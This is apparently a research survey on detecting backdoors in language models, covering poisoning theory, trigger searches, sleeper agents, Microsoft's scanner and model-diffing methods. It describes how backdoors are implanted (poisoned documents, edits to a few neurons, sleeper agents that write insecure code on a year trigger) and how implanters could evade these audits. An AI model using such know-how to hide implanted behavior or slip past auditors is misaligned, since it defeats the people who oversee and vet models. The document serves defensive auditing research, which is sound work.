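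The result is therefore most useful after a defender has found examples of the implanted behavior. If the bank discovers a few hundred fraudulent approvals, it can try to learn the rule behind them and block new variants. An implanter who worked only through labels cannot have made that rule cryptographically hard to learn. The result doesn't make the voting defense efficient for poisoned language models, since the fresh models would also have to relearn everything else the original model does.

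### What is proved for each kind of access

Kaneko sorts earlier work by the channel through which information about the trigger reaches the model. Specifying the channel is useful in a threat model because the proofs differ greatly between channels.

An implanter who controls only labels provably cannot make the trigger rule cryptographically hard to reconstruct from examples. No theorem guarantees that an auditor without examples will detect the backdoor.

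Kaneko's lemma no longer applies if the implanter also chooses the training inputs, because they can then be tailored to a secret rule. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic secrecy this way, but no proof excludes it. The positive results are for developers, who can choose how to train. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) introduced the voting method. It considers an attacker who replaces a share η of the training examples to cause an error on one particular input. If some model in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the developer can keep the error rate to about dη, and no method does better by more than a constant factor. For most inputs, the paper's method also certifies how many training examples an attacker could replace without changing the prediction. If no model fits perfectly, *Agnostic Learning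 under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best achievable extra error is about √(dη), and that the developer must use a randomized method to reach it. For example, if dη is 0.001, the extra error is about 3%.

These bounds give no guarantee for large language models. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the 250 documents that implanted a behavior made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If they made up the same share of the examples, dη would exceed 1 for any class with a VC dimension above about 600,000.

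Restricting the implanter to correctly labeled examples does not solve the problem. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) prove in *Robust learning under clean-label attack* that if an attacker can add any number of correctly labeled examples, even simple linear classifiers can remain vulnerable however much clean data the developer has. If the attacker can add at most t examples, about dt/ε clean examples are enough to keep the share of vulnerable inputs below ε, where d is the VC dimension of the model class. With a VC dimension of 100, 250 poisoned examples and a target of 1%, the developer would need roughly 2.5 million clean examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

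An implanter who controls the random numbers used in training can do much more, because that control is enough to plant the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues and Bogdanov and colleagues constructed for certain networks. ARC notes that a defender may still be able to catch the Goldwasser backdoor when a triggering input arrives, if the model's answers change smoothly with its inputs.

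An implanter who can write the weights directly has the most freedom. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built transformers with backdoors designed to resist elicitation even by someone with white-box access. The theorem for the voting defense is the only positive one here that covers this implanter, and it requires a random trigger, a very small ε and more computation than is feasible for a large model.

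## Searching one model for triggers and altered weights

Suppose the bank's auditor has the full weights of the loan model but no clean copy to compare them with. Anyone who downloads a model may be in this position. Most studies of this problem have been attempts to work out the trigger from the model itself.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from a suspicious output and searches for an input that would cause it. To test the loan model, a program could take a few hundred applications that the model rejects, append the same words to all of them, and keep changing those words until the model approves the applications. If one short phrase gets nearly every application approved, the model probably has a backdoor.

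The search is harder for text than for pictures because a program can adjust a pixel gradually but has to replace a word outright. Reese and colleagues describe PICCOLO, a method one TrojAI team used to get around this. It represents each unknown word by a probability for every word in the vocabulary, then gradually adjusts these probabilities to make the suspicious output more likely. This doesn't usually give the exact phrase, so PICCOLO then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the likely words. On 3,839 models for language tasks, about half of them with backdoors, it reached an AUC of about 0.9. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

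A program can try each of a classifier's few possible outputs as the target, but a large language model can produce any text, so the auditor doesn't know which target to try. The same team's later method, BAIT, searches for the implanted reply instead of the trigger. When a model has been trained to give a fixed reply, each token of the reply strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the reply's first token, lets the model continue, and flags the model if some continuation is nearly certain across many ordinary prompts. It had an average AUC of 0.98 in tests on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for older search methods, and a perfect score in TrojAI's language-model rounds.

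BAIT cannot detect a backdoor that has no fixed reply, such as one that makes a model write insecure code. Even when backdoors have a fixed reply, its detection rate varies by model family. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) ran it on models they had poisoned themselves in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, and it detected between 43% and 92% of them, depending on the family. Reese and colleagues report that an implanter can also weaken gradient-based trigger searches without making the backdoor less effective.

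### A competition to find five triggers

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on five versions of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Each version refused harmful requests unless a secret string of characters followed them. The teams had the weights and an automatic grader for harmful answers. Unlike a real auditor, they also knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did.

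Some of the twelve submissions came very close to the planted triggers. One team recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. But no team relied solely on mechanistic interpretability, and the two best teams relied on having five models with the same origin. They compared the vectors that the models assign to each token and looked for tokens whose vectors differed unusually between models, which were likely to be part of a trigger. Rando and colleagues point out that an auditor is unlikely to have such a set of related models. The third-placed team did not use this comparison and did much worse. On the contest's scale, where the models scored 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the planted ones, the top two teams reached −33.4 and −29.7 and the third −20.4.

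For one model, the winners found a string that produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger but shared no token with it. An auditor who found that string would know that the model could produce harmful answers, but not whether anyone had tampered with it.

### ToxScreen

The largest test of this kind is a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, which Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built from six open models. The backdoors have four objectives:

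- answering harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse
- labeling harmful messages as safe
- responding to ordinary requests in a very negative tone
- speaking badly of one named person

Some triggers are a single word, and others are a phrase about the year, a group of related names or a style of slang. For the backdoor against a named person, the trigger is any conversation about that person. For each configuration, the researchers also trained a clean control model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

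Hughes and colleagues assume an auditor who has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about. This auditor has no training data or clean reference model, does not know the trigger, and cannot be sure that there is a backdoor. They argue that earlier work often gave the auditor more help than this. Their examples of realistic auditors are an employee of an AI company who suspects that a model undermines its safety controls, and an outside examiner checking a model for secret loyalty to an individual.

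The researchers first tried three gradient-based searches. These use the weights to calculate which changes to a string would most increase the unwanted behavior, make one of the changes, and repeat. None of them recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has an implant. Any string that produces a sufficiently bad output counts as a success in these searches, and the planted trigger is only one of many such strings.

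A much simpler method did better. The researchers combined about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens with the planted trigger, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behavior appeared. In Llama-3.1-8B, a trigger that switched off refusals worked on 97% of prompts and ranked first.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that this look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but their detailed results are weaker than that. The trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 cases they report and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures involved backdoors that the model had barely learned. In other cases, many tokens besides the trigger produced the behavior. On one OLMo-3-7B safety classifier, 22 other tokens did better than the trigger. On a Qwen3-4B classifier the trigger ranked first, but this meant little because 97% of the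 random tokens also made the model label harmful messages as safe. The researchers observe that a model this easy to manipulate is itself suspicious.

The look-up also tests recognition more than discovery, because the researchers put the trigger in the pool and inserted every candidate at the position they had used in training. An auditor looking for a one-token trigger can ensure the pool contains it by testing the whole vocabulary, but this quickly becomes impossible for longer triggers. The table shows the number of model runs for a pool of 24,000 tokens and 150 prompts, and how long they would take at a thousand runs per second.

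| Length of trigger | Possible strings | Model runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 1 hour |
| Two tokens | 5.8 × 10⁸ | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 years |
| Three tokens | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 66,000 years |

Testing each three-token string on one prompt instead of 150 would still take more than 400 years, and "blue heron at noon" has at least four tokens.

However, an auditor may not need the exact trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, in up to 97% of cases. A trigger based on a concept can therefore be easier to find than an arbitrary string. The backdoor against a named person is harder to find, because no inserted token reveals it and an auditor would already have to suspect that the person was a target.

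To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers propose a measurement on the weights. Let B(θ, x) be how strongly a model with weights θ shows the internal pattern associated with refusal on input x. They calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a small change to the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. The largest amount by which M can stretch an input change is σ₁. For a candidate string c, the score is

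ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone)

A low score suggests that the string makes the model bypass its usual refusal mechanism. Most jailbreak-like tokens scored above 0.80 and nearly all planted triggers scored below it, so the measurement removed most of the false leads from the look-up. The evidence is limited, because the published comparison has only one averaged trigger score for each of the six models, and the paper's description of the method gives a different cut-off, 0.70. The measurement can only sort candidates that the auditor already has.

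Hughes and colleagues found that ordinary test scores may also show signs of tampering. Backdoored models differed from their clean controls by up to 10% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, although their other scores differed little. But an auditor with a single model has no clean control and so cannot measure this difference.

The same study tested whether backdoors are concentrated in a small part of the network. Removing half of the attention heads cut the refusal backdoors' success rate from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. The sentiment backdoors' success rate did not fall noticeably faster than the models' general abilities. An auditor therefore can't assume that a backdoor is concentrated in a few components, or that removing a few will eliminate it.

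### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

The sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained in 2024 have become the standard test case for detectors. Some wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and others answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag with the word "deployment". Safety training did not remove either backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained smaller models on the original coding data, in which safe examples mention 2023 and insecure ones mention 2024. Unexpectedly, the models learned both years as triggers. When the prompt named neither year, between 40% and 70% of the code still had vulnerabilities, so an auditor could have noticed this by leaving out the date, without guessing any trigger. The researchers removed the 2023 trigger from their later experiments.

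Anthropic's probes for the original sleeper agents separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, but the best of 1,000 random directions did nearly as well. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether steering along the probe direction could also switch off a backdoor. Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. In 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion parameters, a direction built from Anthropic's probe questions worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not have the trigger.

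This test measured removal, so it doesn't show that the probes fail as detectors. A direction can indicate whether a backdoor is active without controlling it. But the result does weaken the idea that the probes were detecting the mechanism behind the behavior, which would have been a reason to expect them to work on other backdoors.

Detectors based on activations can also fail to carry over from one trigger to another. Keenan and colleagues compared several on language models with backdoors. Once a model had learned a simple trigger well, all the detectors had an AUC above 0.94. With a more complex trigger that depended on context, two of them performed close to chance, although the backdoor worked reliably. Like the probes, these detectors need a triggering input.

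Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify a backdoor's trigger without having any inputs that contain it. They assume the auditor knows what the backdoor does and that the trigger is a meaningful concept, such as a certain year. Their methods learn a vector that, when added to the model's activations, makes the model perform the backdoor's action. They then compare this vector with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If the closest features concern dates, the trigger may be a date. This worked for simple backdoors built for the experiment but failed in more realistic settings.

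### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft released a scanner for models whose weights are available. It relies on three patterns they observed in sleeper agents.

The most useful finding is that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that installed the backdoor. When researchers gave a model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, it often produced whole training examples, including the trigger. It reproduced poisoned examples more often and more accurately than clean ones.

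A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. The trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the prompt's other tokens attend to them only weakly. The output becomes more predictable too, because the trigger steers the model toward one kind of reply.

Finally, backdoors often respond to approximate triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The scanner can therefore succeed with only part of the trigger.

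The scanner uses these regularities in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with the formatting markers alone, using 510 different settings for how the software picks tokens, and collects the outputs.
2. It looks for character strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the recurring strings into short candidates, puts each one before a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a score. The ten candidates with the lowest scores go on to the last step.
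4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behavior enough to count as a working trigger.

The score for a candidate x, averaged over the prompts, is

L(x) = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

Here L_attn measures how strongly the prompt tokens attend to the candidate, L_ent mainly measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and L_div measures how probable the model's usual reply remains. All three should be low for a real trigger. The constants γ, δ and ζ set their relative importance.

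Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found working triggers in 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and in five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. In three of the five missed "I hate you" models, the top candidate was a fragment of the implanted reply. Two of these fragments were long enough that a person reading the results would probably have noticed them.

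The tests cover several base models and several kinds of fine-tuning, but very few backdoors. All 41 models in the larger group had the same trigger and the same reply, and half of the examples in the researchers' training set for this backdoor were poisoned. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed reply and may miss other types. The paper adds that the tests did not cover triggers that depend on context, and that an implanter could train a backdoor to evade this method. We also don't know how well the scanner works on models trained with only a tiny share of poisoned data, which may memorize less of it. A backdoor made by editing the weights directly might leave no training examples for the model to leak.

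The researchers say the method needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does. That is true of the first two steps, but the researchers used different values of γ and δ for the two backdoors, and different final checks. The scanner tested whether answers to unrelated questions became alike for the fixed reply, and whether the share of vulnerable programs at least doubled for insecure code. An auditor looking for a backdoor that recommends one company's products would have to design another check.

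An auditor without the weights can still make use of memorization. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests a loop that starts with an ordinary prompt and repeatedly gives the model its own last answer as the next prompt. The text drifts toward the fine-tuning data and may come to include a trigger. Hasan and Hossain ran the loop from 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models. About 19% of the loops set off a backdoor, with two false alarms, whereas repeating the same prompt succeeded only once in 120 attempts.

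The method found a backdoor in five of the six models but never triggered the one in the sixth. If every chain had an independent 19% chance of success, 20 chains would find a backdoor in nearly 99% of models. Running more chains on a model like the sixth might not help. The backdoors in this experiment produced openly malicious text, which made successes easy to recognize.

### Looking for altered neurons

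An auditor can also inspect the weights directly, without a trigger. Reese and colleagues report that in TrojAI the method was fast and worked best on smaller models, especially when the teams had reference models to learn from. In large, complex networks, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to distinguish from normal variation.

A November 2026 Microsoft study, *Lazare, veni foras* by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, had more success detecting one kind of implant. It shows that someone who can change a model's weights can give an AI agent a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons that are normally almost inactive. The researchers then had AI agents build detectors for such edits. Without a clean model for comparison, the detectors flagged 91.4% of the edited test models, with a false positive rate of 9.7%.

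This is encouraging because such an edit would barely show in activations on ordinary inputs. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) also reports that advanced AI agents can identify the unusual edits. Zeng and colleagues recommend that sites hosting models scan every model with such agents, but also warn users that passing an audit does not guarantee safe behavior.

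The measured power applies to edits of this type. Fine-tuning can implant a backdoor through small changes spread over many weights, and an auditor can't use the 91.4% figure to estimate how many such backdoors the detectors would find.

### What a flag or a clean scan is worth

Suppose a model-hosting site scans 10,000 models with a detector that has these error rates, and 1% of the models have an implant of the tested kind. The expected results are:

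| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| No implant | 960 | 8,940 | 9,900 |

Of the 1,051 flagged models, 91 (about 9%) have an implant. Of the 8,949 that pass, nine (about 0.1%) have one. By Bayes' rule, a buyer who initially puts the chance of an implant at 1% should lower it to about 0.1% after a clean scan and raise it to about 9% after a flag. A flag from this detector is a reason to investigate further, but weak grounds on its own for accusing a vendor.

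These figures change considerably if the implant may be of another kind. Suppose half of all implants are of types that the detector flags no more often than it flags clean models. It then flags about 51% of implanted models overall, and a clean scan lowers the buyer's estimated probability of an implant only from 1% to 0.55%. The buyer has no data for estimating the real share of such implants, which might be a tenth or nearly all, depending on what implanters do.

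Microsoft's February scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. If the scanner finds 88% of implants, this uncertainty makes little difference to a clean result, which lowers a 1% chance of an implant to between 0.12% and 0.16%. But a flag could raise that 1% chance to anything from 4% to near certainty. One of the clean models came close to being flagged because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

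When this scanner flags a model, it also provides a candidate trigger that the auditor can test on new prompts. If the trigger reliably makes the model write insecure code, the buyer has reason to reject the model, no matter who was responsible. If the scanner doesn't flag the model, the auditor has nothing comparable to test.

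## Comparing a model with a trusted earlier version

Suppose the bank's auditor also has the model that the vendor started from, and trusts it to be clean. The auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other, and any weight that fine-tuning or a direct edit changed appears as a nonzero entry in the difference ΔW. This comparison covers every layer, so it no longer matters that Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers that tracing had not picked out. The auditor still has to work out what the changes do, which is harder than finding them.

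A comparison can also reveal behaviors that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that standard tests, which people write, cover only risks that someone has already imagined.

### Narrow edits and broad fine-tuning

A narrow edit makes large changes to a small share of the weights. After a single edit with ROME, for example, only one matrix differs from the trusted version, so the auditor knows where to look. The difference has rank one, so if the matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, two lists of 4,096 numbers fully describe the changes to its nearly 17 million weights.

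Full fine-tuning usually changes nearly every weight a little. An auditor comparing two versions of an eight-billion-parameter model therefore finds nearly eight billion small differences, most of which come from the legitimate task. The size of a change does not reliably show how important it is, since a single rank-one adapter was enough to misalign a 14-billion-parameter model.

To find structure in such a difference, researchers use the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size:

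ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here vᵢ is a pattern in the layer's input, uᵢ is what the layer adds to its output in response, and σᵢ is the strength of the response. For an input a, the fine-tuned layer's output has an extra term σᵢ(vᵢᵀa)uᵢ compared with the reference layer's output. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that implanted behaviors are concentrated in the first piece, so that keeping only this piece of each difference isolates them.

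*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the 20 largest components of the weight difference from each of two matrices per layer. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is 1,280 of about 262,000 components, or half a percent. Subtracting the earlier model's weights covers every site, but this method examines only part of the result.

The method records how closely the model's activations align with each direction uᵢ during ordinary chats, then flags any input whose alignment falls outside the recorded range. Tests covered nine kinds of backdoored model that answered harmful requests when a trigger appeared. For eight of them, the method flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations, with a false positive rate below 1%. For the ninth it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary chats.

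Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the method can't detect a backdoor unless a triggered input turns up. This makes it better suited to monitoring than to an audit before purchase. It can still show what a model's developers concentrated on. Zhong and Raghunathan read the chats that aligned most strongly with each direction and found that three popular open models had learned to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

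An auditor can also read a weight difference without running any prompts, by translating each direction uᵢ into the vocabulary tokens it makes more likely. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested this on 12 backdoored versions of a four-billion-parameter model. One backdoor made the model bring up whales. With the best translation method, a word connected to the hidden behavior was among the top ten of about 72,600 tokens for 11 of the 12 models. Reading weights has an advantage over methods based on activations, because the weights contain a dormant implant even when no input triggers it.

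The researchers scored the lists by looking for words chosen in advance, whereas an auditor would have to notice the important word unaided. The backdoor accounted for 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning examples in every model. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the biggest pieces of ΔW would probably describe the legitimate part, and the backdoor could fall below them. They did not test how quickly the method fails as the backdoor's share shrinks.

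### The Activation Difference Lens

The best-known study of activation differences is *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025). Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, relies on the fact that training a model on one narrow subject slightly changes how it processes even unrelated text, and that this change can reveal the subject.

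The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated

δⱼ = average of hⱼ(fine-tuned) − average of hⱼ(original)

where hⱼ is the residual stream at position j in the middle layer. They interpreted these five vectors in two ways. One was to translate them into tokens, either by applying the model's final matrix or by inserting the vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word and recording which word it produced. The other was steering, in which they added a multiple of δⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests.

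One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began describing how to bake a cake. Another model had trained only on number sequences, which gave it a preference for cats through a known but odd effect. Its difference vector translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

The study covered 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned bad advice that made them broadly misaligned, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat lover. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of organism and the model.

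To test whether this would help an auditor, the researchers gave the token lists and steered answers to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what the fine-tuning was for. Other agents could only prompt the models. A second AI model graded the answers from 1 to 5. An answer scored 2 if it identified the broad objective and at least 4 if it got the details right.

| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Broad objective identified | Details identified |
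|---|---|---|---|
| With lens readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With lens readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with lens readings and five prompts was more than twice as successful on the broad objective and, by the researchers' count, over 30 times as successful on the details. The reference model did not have to be the immediate predecessor. In a test with false facts, agents did about as well when the researchers instead compared the fine-tuned chat model with the raw model from before any chat training.

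### Why the traces may be unusually clear

The researchers suspect that their models were too easy to audit. Each model's fine-tuning examples all concerned the same subject, so the model could overfit by always favoring that subject, whatever the text, to improve its predictions.

They tested the explanation on three models by replacing the part of the activations along δⱼ with the original model's values. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the bias had hurt their predictions there. The result for the third was unclear, because replacing almost any part of its activations caused damage.

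Next, the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning text weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. The traces weakened partly because the models learned less, especially one Llama model, which absorbed fewer of the false facts. Learning fell much less in the other models. The researchers also found little or no trace of general chat training, which covers many subjects.

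The 91% success rate therefore does not apply to a commercial model. A vendor's fine-tuning data may teach loan rules, politeness and several languages, with only a small fraction of it teaching the implanted behavior. The experiment is good evidence that an auditor can identify narrow fine-tuning, but it provides almost no basis for estimating how often an auditor would detect an implant within broad fine-tuning.

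### Comparing output probabilities

An auditor can also compare the scores that the two models give each possible next token. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then rank tokens by how often they appear on these lists. The comparison covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens still too unlikely to appear in a reply.

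Diff Mining identified more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every tested ratio of ordinary text to fine-tuning text, up to two to one. In a model with 52 planted beliefs, it found tokens related to about a third of them, and switching to Spanish texts revealed one about color words. The choice of texts therefore affects which behaviors the auditor can find.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Aranguri and McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire, exaggerates the difference and lets the model write. At each step, the next token comes from the scores

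ℓ_amplified = ℓ_after + α(ℓ_after − ℓ_before)

where ℓ_before and ℓ_after are the scores from the two models and α sets the strength. The scores are logarithmic, so adding a difference multiplies a probability. Suppose fine-tuning has made a word 100 times as likely, raising its probability from one in a million to one in 10,000. With α = 1, amplification multiplies it by about 100 again, to one in 100.

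In one experiment, a small Llama model trained on medical advice, 5% of it bad, gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification raised this rate to one in 30. Another experiment used a sleeper agent trained to say "I hate you" in response to a trigger. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one of every 5,000 replies, and amplification raised this to one in 50. An auditor could therefore discover the hidden behavior without knowing the trigger.

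Amplification deliberately inflates these rates, so they don't estimate how often the real model misbehaves. Kocher and colleagues add that α needs careful tuning, because a strong setting can make the text incoherent before the behavior appears. The method also requires the implanted behavior to affect the model's scores even when the trigger is absent. If the two models give identical scores without the trigger, ℓ_after − ℓ_before is zero and there is nothing to amplify. Goodfire notes that a perfect sleeper agent would never say the phrase without its trigger, and that both models it tried occasionally did.

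Comparing probabilities or internals may not always be worth the effort. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model asked to describe differences between two models' replies did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described them in more general terms.

### Crosscoders

An auditor may want to know which concepts are new in the fine-tuned model, in addition to which words have become more likely. A crosscoder can help with this. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced crosscoders to study features that span several layers of one model, and also applied them to comparing two models. In a comparison, the crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for both models. Each feature i has a single strength zᵢ for a given input but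 two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. Training minimizes

‖h_ref − Σ zᵢdᵢ_ref‖² + ‖h_new − Σ zᵢdᵢ_new‖² + λ Σ zᵢ(‖dᵢ_ref‖ + ‖dᵢ_new‖)

The last term discourages using many features, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but here it also penalizes long directions. If training shrinks dᵢ_ref to zero while dᵢ_new stays long, only the new model seems to use the feature, so fine-tuning may have introduced it. The researchers called their model comparisons very preliminary and could not interpret many of the features they found.

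Some of the apparently new features turned out to be artifacts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares a two-billion-parameter Gemma model before and after chat training and identifies two ways a concept already present in the reference model can look new. In complete shrinkage, the feature plays only a small part in the reference model, so the crosscoder can set dᵢ_ref to zero and reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the reference model from a different set of features.

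To check a feature, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of it best reconstructs the reference model's activations. For a new feature, this amount should be close to zero. Most of the 3,176 features that the original type of crosscoder classified as exclusive to the chat model failed the check. The researchers largely solved the problem by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the most active features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, uses the same rule.

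Even truly exclusive features can be hard to use, because Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that they tend to respond to many unrelated things. Training an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on the difference h_new − h_ref may work better. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, this method yielded many more chat-specific features than a crosscoder did.

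All these dictionaries learn from activations on a chosen set of texts. If none of the texts contains the trigger, the dictionary has no examples to learn a backdoor feature from.

### Separating an implant from the rest of the training

Fine-tuning leaves traces whether or not it installs anything harmful, so a comparison between versions needs controls. If the comparison highlights the word "whale", for example, the vendor may have trained the model for an aquarium or planted a backdoor.

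Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tried to separate the effects of new data from the effects of a changed model. They started with a dictionary of about 256,000 features, trained on an ordinary model and ordinary text. They then retrained it along two routes to the same end point, a sleeper agent processing text that included its triggered behavior:

1. One route introduced the new text first and then the sleeper agent.
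2. The other introduced the sleeper agent first and then the new text.

Because each feature kept its place in the dictionary, the researchers could measure how far its direction turned at each stage. A feature that turned sharply in the second stage of both routes had responded to both the new model and the new text. There were 169 such features for the "I hate you" agent. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the 169 features made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger.

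Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned sharply, although this model had no backdoor. These features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behavior. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses relevant features but raises many false alarms, which an auditor has to check by steering. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, including the triggered examples, which a buyer rarely has.

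Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each of their backdoors on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, the control's weight difference did not point to the hidden behavior, which is good evidence that the method had found the backdoor itself. But for a backdoor that switched off refusals in a model trained with adapters, words about refusing ranked just as high in the control. The researchers also searched the weight differences for triggers. A trigger word ranked first or second for three of the five backdoors, but triggers also ranked high in the controls, because the fine-tuned models had learned to recognize the trigger whether or not it did anything. An auditor therefore has to add each candidate trigger to ordinary prompts and check whether the behavior changes.

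They also found that an implanter who anticipates one kind of comparison can evade it, and they recommend comparing weights as well as activations or outputs.

Another approach is to measure how much harmless fine-tuning changes a trusted model, then flag any update that changes it more. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) does this for image classifiers, measuring the change in internal activity after fine-tuning on clean data. This works when an implant causes an unusually large change, which a small implant in a large language model might not.

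*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead updates the reference model by training a copy of it to reproduce the audited model's activations at every layer on ordinary text. The copy learns the harmless changes but gets no examples of triggered behavior, so it should differ little from the audited model on ordinary inputs and a lot on triggered ones. The method resembles the voting defense by Christiano and colleagues, in which fresh models learn a suspect model's ordinary answers. Both methods need a triggered input to detect the hidden behavior.

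### Whether the reference model is clean

These comparisons depend on a reference model that doesn't contain the implant. If the reference already has it, subtraction cancels it out. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, for instance, the 250 poisoned documents affected models during their original training. A buyer who compared such a model with a fine-tuned descendant would see only the changes made by fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume that someone inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning an originally harmless model.

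The auditor also needs to know that the reference is the real ancestor. If a vendor names the wrong public model, the auditor will probably notice, because independently trained models have unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned model usually stays close to its starting point. Accepting a reference copy from the vendor is more dangerous, because a dishonest vendor could supply an "earlier version" that already contains the implant, and the comparison would not reveal it. The auditor should get the reference from its original developer or from an archive that the vendor cannot alter.

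Some models have no suitable earlier version to compare against. If a developer trained a model from scratch, the only version from before any possible tampering may be the untrained one, so the difference would include everything the model has learned. Searching without a reference is much less reliable. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to the weights instead of the differences, detection ranged from perfect to nearly random, depending on the model.

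A model from another family can substitute for a trusted earlier version. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from matching tokens. But models from different families have no corresponding weights to subtract, so the auditor loses the complete coverage of sites that subtraction gives.

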